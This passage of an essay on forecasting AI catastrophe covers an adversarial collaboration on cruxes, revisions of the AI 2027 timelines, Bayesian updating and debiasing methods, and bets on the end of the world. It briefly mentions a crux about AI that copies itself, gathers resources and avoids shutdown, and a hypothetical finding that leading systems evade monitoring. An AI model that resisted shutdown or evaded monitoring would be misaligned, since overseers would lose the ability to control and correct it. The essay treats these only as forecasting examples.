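Another approach is to ask people in advance what would change their minds. A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's confidence in a larger claim. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration" in which opponents worked together to find cruxes. It took place in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

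The 22 participants considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried about AI, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, and each had to summarise the other's view.

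The sceptics' median credence rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent over the course of the project, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six gave the same reason from outside the discussions, that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each side could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

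The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, nearly all of which would be resolved by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on the best 33, and about an hour each on four that the organisers developed further. For each crux, they gave the probability that it would happen and their credence in catastrophe if it did. The researchers then used the martingale property to calculate their credence if it did not. For example, a worried person at 25 percent might give a crux a 20 percent chance of happening and say that it would lower their credence to 6.2 percent. They must then expect their credence to rise to 29.7 percent if it doesn't happen, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

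Rosenberg and colleagues gave each crux two scores. The "value of information" is how much a person can expect the answer to change their credence, and the "value of discrimination" is how much the answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people's credences. An event that would greatly change everyone's view can still score low if it is very unlikely.

The question whose answer would most narrow the gap between sceptics and worried participants was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration would change their views. Worried participants said they would become somewhat less worried if several more years of progress produced no such system. Yet for a typical pair of opponents, the answer would reduce the gap only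 from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5 percent. Questions about AI's economic effects, which people often argue about, would do little to narrow the gap.

Small expected changes in forecasts were partly unavoidable. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it above 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of reaching 1 percent already averages out to 0.1 percent. Worried participants mostly wanted to know whether research on controlling AI would succeed, while sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and whether AI systems would seek power in harmful ways.

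The sceptics and the worried group disagreed largely about timing and about which past cases to trust. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI, close to the worried group's 40 percent. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group reasoned from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

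The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this may come from what they predict rather than from their temperament, since anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make such theories more reliable.

Eight weeks of argument may not be enough to change a settled view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that among scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34 percent said beliefs had changed, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent said it was complicated. The AI participants at least named observations that would change their views, which Tomas has never done.

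### The moving dates of AI 2027

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive change more often than forecasts of extinction, so they offer more to test. The best-known recent example is the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, and one co-author, Eli Lifland, is a superforecaster. Kokotajlo had also written an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it later read like a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the years it predicted.

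Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and sooner in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their forecasts for when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Within about three months, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

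Kokotajlo gave specific reasons for moving his forecast earlier. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. After new results, Kokotajlo estimated that this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. Roughly a third of his revision therefore seems to come from his judgment about what an automated coder needs, and most of the rest from measurements.

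The martingale property applies to the credence in a fixed claim, not to a median date, which can shift predictably without any fault in reasoning. So a date that moves "later, then sooner" can't be judged in the same way as the credence that swung between 0.2 and 0.5. Suppose a forecaster gives an invention a 10 percent chance of arriving in each year, if it hasn't arrived already. The median is always about 6.6 years away, so the median date moves a year later with every year that passes without the invention.

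Augenblick and Rabin also prove that if we don't know how widely a forecaster thought the outcomes might vary, any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from correct updating. For example, an 18-month shift in the expected date is large for someone sure that the event will happen within three years, but small for someone who thinks it could happen as late as 2060.

To apply the test, we would need Kokotajlo's credence in a claim such as "an automated coder will exist before 2030". Suppose it had gone from 0.6 to 0.5 during 2025 and then to 0.7. The total movement would be 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, which is ordinary. Nothing in the record so far suggests that he changes his mind too much, and he has moved in both directions, which is evidence against a locked belief.

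### Other forecasters moved the same way

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the predicted dates of fifteen forecasters and groups, including Dario Amodei and Metaculus, who have each made at least two precise predictions. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 several moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The chart is approximate because it rounds the timing of each forecast to one of four points and the forecasts use somewhat different definitions.

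Its author says that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict their next revision, but admits to feeling able to. If the author means only that the next revision will probably be towards another earlier date, there may be no mistake, because a small chance of a large delay could balance it. If the author expects an earlier date on average, even after allowing for that chance, they should revise the forecast now.

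A larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, changed less. It repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 with answers from April and May 2026 on how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale up to 10 on which credit cards are 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A change in membership can't explain the rise, because 264 of these people answered both times. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. With only two surveys, we can't tell whether the panel became more sceptical in late 2025 and then reversed.

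The experts also seem to have given a forecast that they could have foreseen revising. When the 2026 survey began, the best AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80 percent success. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but their median date for eight hours was 2030. Unless they expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, they should have chosen an earlier date. The two medians can reflect different people's answers, so this doesn't prove that any one expert was inconsistent. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

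### Responding to evidence or to one another

Forecasters may change their estimates together because they respond well to the same evidence or because they copy one another. Both are probably happening here. METR's measurements showed faster progress in early 2026, a good reason to expect automated coding sooner. But Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and use the same model, and they also gave a little weight to what researchers at AI companies were saying. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mainly saw such a change as a sign of new evidence, and less as social pressure. Even so, fifteen forecasters moving in the same direction provide much weaker evidence than fifteen independent confirmations would.

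Forecasters sometimes revise their views only because they have thought more. In a comment under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster corrected a recent statement of theirs after thinking more carefully, and admitted that their views weren't very stable on reflection. This is honest, but it adds a change of view to the forecaster's record that no new evidence prompted.

To separate these causes, researchers would need the same people to record every month how likely they think a fixed set of dated claims is, before seeing anyone else's answers. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when the total movement across all records is at least 3. If the average movement is 0.05 per record, that takes about 60 records, and more if the same news affects them all. METR publishes its results on known dates, so researchers could check whether forecasters change their forecasts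 after a surprising result or only after a prominent colleague does. Researchers could also show other people's forecasts to a randomly chosen half of the group.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) usefully surveys the same people repeatedly, but answers to some of its questions depend on participants' opinions of their peers as well as their reading of the evidence. For example, participants predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives this century, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected a report that had presented answers to a similar question as ordinary probabilities, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

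The adversarial collaboration has already collected the hardest part of the data. In 2023, its 22 participants wrote down how much each of 33 events would change their beliefs. If researchers ask the same people again as those events happen or fail to happen, they can compare each person's actual change with the change that person predicted.

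## A working method for keeping the forecast open

Like those 22 participants, anyone can write down how future events would change their credences and check later whether they updated as planned, even without a research team. A full method has five steps: spread credence over all three outlooks, write down in advance what each one predicts, update on a schedule, record and score the forecasts, and invite an opponent. Psychologists have tested versions of these steps, though mostly on questions that resolve within months.

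Suppose Ines turns from solar storms to AI and considers the years up to 2050. Her credence is 60 percent for a steady state, 30 percent for a transformation without a catastrophe, and 10 percent for a catastrophe caused by AI. These outcomes cover every case and don't overlap, so she can raise her credence in one only by lowering it in another.

### Spreading the credence

Evidence can never raise a credence of zero, so Ines gives each of the three outlooks a credence above zero. Someone who compares catastrophe only with a future like the present will take any sign of rapid change as a sign of catastrophe, and having three outlooks guards against this common mistake.

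Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that people judge less one-sidedly after they explain any plausible alternative outcome, even if it isn't the exact opposite of the one they first had in mind. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, review a similar experiment. Participants saw data showing no link between a taste for risk and success as a firefighter, then explained why the two might be linked. Those who also explained a second possible relationship read the data more accurately than those who explained only one. In another experiment, explaining an implausible alternative didn't help, so Ines should write the best case she can for each outlook.

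Axt and To mention that the technique may work because people split the difference between two possibilities, or because they feel less certain and drift towards the middle. In that case it would also make a good extreme forecast worse. Someone who rightly gives an asteroid impact a chance of 1 in a million shouldn't move towards 50 percent after imagining one. Ines therefore needs to use base rates along with the technique.

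### Writing down what each outlook predicts

Ines chooses two events that could happen within the next two years. The first is a capability advance in which an AI system completes a month of a skilled engineer's work without help. She thinks this has a 10 percent chance in a steady-state world and a 50 percent chance in either of the others. The second is a safety finding by independent testers that the leading systems still evade monitoring after their developers' best attempts to prevent it. She gives this a 60 percent chance if a catastrophe is coming and 30 percent otherwise.

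When the capability advance happens, she multiplies each credence by the matching likelihood and gets 0.06, 0.15 and 0.05. She then divides each result by their total, 0.26, to get her new credences. She does the same after the safety finding.

| | Steady state | Transformation | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting credence | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of the capability advance | 10% | 50% | 50% |
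| Credence after the advance | 23% | 58% | 19% |
| Chance of the safety finding | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Credence after both | 19% | 48% | 32% |

The advance nearly doubles Ines's credence in both catastrophe and transformation, but only because it lowers her credence in steady state. Catastrophe is still one third as likely as transformation, so the advance doesn't favour one over the other. The safety finding does favour catastrophe over transformation, and raises the ratio from 1:3 to 2:3. Before Ines changes a number, she should ask which outlooks the evidence favours, and over which others. Anyone who counts every impressive new system as a step towards extinction, or towards paradise, has skipped that question.

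She writes the likelihoods in the table beforehand because people who know how something turned out find it hard to remember how uncertain they were. Doing so also commits her to a response if the news goes the other way. Without the capability advance, her credences would have become 73, 20 and 7 percent. If the advance had come and the testers had then found no evasion, her credence in catastrophe would have fallen from 19 to 12 percent.

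The technique called "consider the opposite" consists mainly of asking how one would have treated the opposite result. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested the technique on how people weigh new evidence about social issues and how they check their impressions of someone's personality. In one version, people asked themselves whether they would have rated a study's quality the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. This reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, probably because it gives them something definite to do.

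The technique also helps people judge how confident to be. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked people to write down reasons for and against each possible answer to a general-knowledge question before stating how sure they were. Their confidence then matched their accuracy better, and a second experiment showed that the improvement came from the reasons against the chosen answer.

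Later results are more modest. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, considering the opposite lowered some inflated ratings of a supplier by about 0.3 standard deviations and made no detectable difference to others. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, failed to replicate a finding that students became less overconfident about an exam after listing reasons they might do badly. The bias itself may also be less common than its fame suggests. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* concludes that mixed evidence infrequently drives people with moderate views to extremes. Considering the opposite takes a minute, so it is worth doing for a small benefit, but it won't change a belief like Tomas's.

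### Updating on a schedule

Ines reviews her forecast on the first day of each quarter, whether or not anything has happened. Otherwise she would tend to revise it after dramatic news and overlook the quiet months, which are also evidence.

The best data on updating come from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years and 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Participants could revise their answers as often as they liked. In the second year, superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams and 1.4 for people working alone. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*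 (2015), which analyses more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, lists frequent updating among the main predictors of accuracy.

Neglected forecasts did badly. When people forecast 100 percent during the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent in the last fifth.

These are correlations, and keen forecasters probably read more as well as revising more often. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found the link between updating and accuracy in all four years, but it was much weaker in the last two. Forecasters can also revise too much, like Augenblick and Rabin's volunteers, whose forecasts moved 20 percent more than they should have. Ines should therefore review the forecast often but usually change it only a little.

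### Recording and scoring

Ines can't score her forecast for 2050 yet, but she can score the short-range predictions that follow from it. One is the 26 percent chance of the capability advance, calculated above from her starting credences. She can also give each outlook its own Brier score. When the advance happens, steady state scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, while transformation and catastrophe both score 0.25. More questions like this one would not help her choose between those two, so she also needs questions about safety.

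A score on one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, the base rate for a four-month period, and sensibly went lower as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Teams with training in probability scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone, although they did better over the whole tournament.

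The next table gives average scores in the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues count the error on both "yes" and "no", so scores on a yes-or-no question range from 0 to 2, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
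| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Chang and colleagues found that trained forecasters scored between 6 and 12 percent better than untrained ones over four years. They assigned the training at random, so it very likely caused the improvement. Trained forecasters who explained a forecast by comparing similar past cases were especially accurate, though they may have used such comparisons mainly on easier questions.

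The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret. Mellers and colleagues put the top 2 percent of forecasters from the first year into teams together, so the teams' scores reflect selection and unusual effort as well as the benefit of working with other skilled forecasters.

### Assuming that the forecast has failed

A premortem is an exercise in which team members assume their plan has failed badly and each write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised it, wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at identifying the reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in the 1989 experiment behind this claim only gave about 30 percent more reasons; nobody checked whether those reasons were any good.

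Collins also describes an experiment that compared premortems with brainstorming. Teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers reviewed a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. The premortem teams were also better at spotting the surprises that had occurred in the real project.

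*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found that students lost more confidence in a cybersecurity plan after a premortem than after imagining success or doing an unrelated task. The effect was large, at 0.81 standard deviations, but the study had only 53 students. *Improving Planning* compared premortems with imagining the worst case and found that premortems produced more reasons for failure in one experiment but not in another.

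Losing confidence helps only people who had too much of it, and it doesn't always lead them to act. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made people less confident, but also led them to blame more of their imagined failures on bad luck and other things outside their control. People who did a premortem did no more than other participants to improve their results.

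Ines should assume that her forecast has turned out to be wrong. If she instead imagined that civilisation had collapsed and listed the causes, she would probably come to find collapse more likely, just as Carroll's students found Jimmy Carter's victory more likely after imagining it. She can picture 2050 three times, once under each outlook, and each time spend equally long explaining what she missed in 2026.

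### Inviting an opponent

An opponent can find mistakes that a forecaster working alone would miss. In *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task*, people tried to discover the hidden rule behind sequences of playing cards. Those whose partner tried to disprove their guesses found more rules than people given no instructions. So did people told to both consider several hypotheses and try to disprove them. Considering several hypotheses wasn't enough on its own, so Ines can't stop after the first step of her method.

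In the Good Judgment Project, people forecast better in teams than alone, and even teammates who couldn't persuade them supplied news articles and criticism. But those questions had answers due in months, and in the adversarial collaboration on AI, eight weeks of discussion hardly moved either side. Ines should expect an opponent to improve her list of predictions more than her final number. She might ask the opponent to fill in the likelihoods for both events, since two people can disagree about 2050 and still agree on what a test result would mean.

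If nobody who disagrees with her is available, the forecaster can imagine someone who does. Axt and To describe people who estimated quantities such as the weight of a grand piano, then guessed what a person who disagreed with them would say. Averaging their own estimate with that guess was more accurate than averaging it with what they imagined an ally would say.

### From three months to 2050

The tournament questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Even over these short periods, the untrained people working alone scored 0.46 in the first week, barely better than if they had answered 50 percent to every question. Forecasts for 2050 cover a far longer period, so they have much more time to go wrong.

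Forecasters of catastrophe also lack the conditions that make training work. Axt and To list these as plentiful practice, clear outcomes, feedback on the task itself and a willingness to admit the need to learn. Weather forecasters have all four when they predict rain, which they do very well. Yet in one experiment they were more overconfident than university students on general-knowledge questions. Skill does sometimes carry over to other tasks. Sellier et al. (2019) found that business students who had played a training game about confirmation bias later made better decisions in a case study that didn't mention the training. But the case study had a better and a worse answer, which someone could point out afterwards.

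Practice can't easily correct a bad starting estimate for rare events. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and AI experts put it at 3 percent. To compare these forecasts by results, we would want something like a hundred independent dangers of the same kind. The chance that none of them happened would be 68 percent on the superforecasters' figure and 5 percent on the experts'. But there is only one such danger, and if it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. The five steps can make Ines's credences respond properly to evidence, but they can't show that her starting figure of 10 percent was right.

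### Betting on the end of the world

A bet makes people state their terms exactly, as Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon did when they bet on the prices of five metals. But an ordinary bet on the end of the world doesn't work, because a believer who won couldn't collect.

The economist Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would not end the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, so that Yudkowsky could spend it before the world ended if he was right. If biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth on that date, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

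This makes the bet hard to distinguish from a loan. Money doubles in 13 years at about 5.5 percent a year, so Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that inflation-adjusted interest rates would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage wouldn't have to be repaid after the end of the world either.

The terms therefore reveal little about what either man believes. If Caplan could have earned 2 percent a year elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to about $129. Where p is the chance that the world ends first, the bet was better for him on average as long as

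**200 × (1 − p) > 129**

which is true for any p below about 35 percent. For someone in Yudkowsky's position, who values a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, the bet pays on average only if p is above 50 percent. But if a bank would lend to him at 2 percent, he should go to the bank whatever he believes, because he would owe less if the world survived and nothing if it didn't. Yudkowsky commented that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two large bets in 2016, Caplan kept winning, and he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of the world's survival.

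Another believer, Greg Colbourn, has since accepted steeper terms. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Colbourn $250 in exchange for $500 in 2030, less than four years later, a return of more than 19 percent a year. That is better evidence of real worry, although people may also make small bets for publicity. Larger bets require the sceptic to trust a person who expects never to repay. One commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, a post about a larger bet, suggests paying in donations to make this easier. Another commenter could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10 percent interest, so some believers cannot borrow from a bank instead of betting.

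Betting on something else is often better. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet on whether AI will change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Like Ines's capability advance, the bet separates steady state from the other two outlooks but can't distinguish between those two. Karnofsky should be alive to collect in most of the futures where he wins.

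People can bet on safety findings to separate transformation from catastrophe. After the capability advance, Ines thinks there is a 36 percent chance that the testers will report evasion. An opponent who agrees with her likelihoods but gives catastrophe a credence of 80 percent should put the chance at 54 percent. If Ines pays the opponent $55 when the testers report evasion and receives $45 when they don't, each expects to gain about $9. The bet will be settled within two years, probably while both are still alive.

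### Acting on a small probability

People who want others to act on a danger may feel that they have to call it likely. They don't, because even an unlikely danger can justify a precaution, as it did for the villager who heard that the stream was poisoned. If the precaution removes only a share r of the chance p of catastrophe, and H is the harm and C the cost, it is worthwhile when

**p × r × H > C**

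Suppose that avoiding a catastrophe is worth $100 trillion, and that a $100 billion programme of inspections and safety research would cut the chance of it by a tenth. The programme pays for itself if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 1 percent. At 5 percent, it would prevent an expected $500 billion of harm, five times its cost. Someone who thinks there will be no catastrophe could still support the programme, and probably would if they thought about it as they do about fire insurance.

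A campaigner who exaggerated that 5 percent to 50 would gain nothing, since the programme was already worth paying for. The exaggeration could also make a harmful policy look justified. Halting the technology altogether might cut the chance of catastrophe by 80 percent but cost $20 trillion, mostly in lost benefits, so it would be worthwhile only if p were above 25 percent. At the actual estimate of 5 percent, the halt would cost five times what it saves. Ines should support the inspections throughout her example, but she should oppose the halt when catastrophe is at 10 or 19 percent and support it at 32 percent. The safety finding changed her mind, and the capability advance alone would not have justified a halt.

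The formula is less trustworthy for tiny probabilities. If H is large enough, even a chance of one in a billion seems to justify any expense, and nobody can tell one in a billion from one in a million. When researchers changed how they asked members of the public about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, the estimate went from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million. A precaution that is worthwhile only at one end of such a range needs more justification than the formula provides. The calculation should also include any dangers the precaution itself creates.

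### Staying committed

Some people object that anyone who keeps revising a belief will never finish anything that depends on it. A safety researcher needs years to complete a project, and a movement that reconsiders its basic question every month will lose members to one that doesn't.

The objection is partly right, which is one reason to update on a schedule, but it overstates how much doubt weakens commitment. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams that each listed about 18 reasons their video game might fail. Few of the teams scaled back their designs. They may have been too committed, since an overcomplicated game was one of the dangers they had listed.

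Ines can also tie her commitment to a threshold instead of a belief. If she decides to work on inspections as long as her credence in catastrophe stays above 1 percent, she can carry on whether it rises from 10 to 19 to 32 percent or falls to 7. She has also said in advance what would make her stop. Deciding early helps people keep to a plan in other areas too. Axt and To cite a programme in which employees committed to future retirement savings before they had the money, and more than tripled what they saved.

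### Numbers that look too exact

The other common objection is that nobody knows whether the chance of catastrophe is 5, 10 or 20 percent, so giving a number implies knowledge that nobody has. This is a fair objection to a forecast as precise as 32.3 percent. Ines can find out how far to trust her forecast by starting from a different probability and applying the same two pieces of evidence.

| Starting credences | Credences after both events |
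|---|---|
| 75%, 20%, 5% | 33%, 44%, 22% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 19%, 48%, 32% |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 9%, 45%, 45% |

Her final credence in catastrophe could reasonably be anywhere from about 20 to 45 percent, and she should say so. But some conclusions don't depend on where she starts. In every row, catastrophe became at least twice as likely as before, and its odds relative to transformation doubled. The inspections are worthwhile in all three rows, but the halt is worthwhile only in the last two. She and her opponents should therefore spend their time on the halt, since that decision depends on her credence.

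Stating the forecast in words wouldn't remove this uncertainty. If Ines had called catastrophe "a real possibility" both before and after the two events, her credence could have tripled without anyone, including Ines, noticing.
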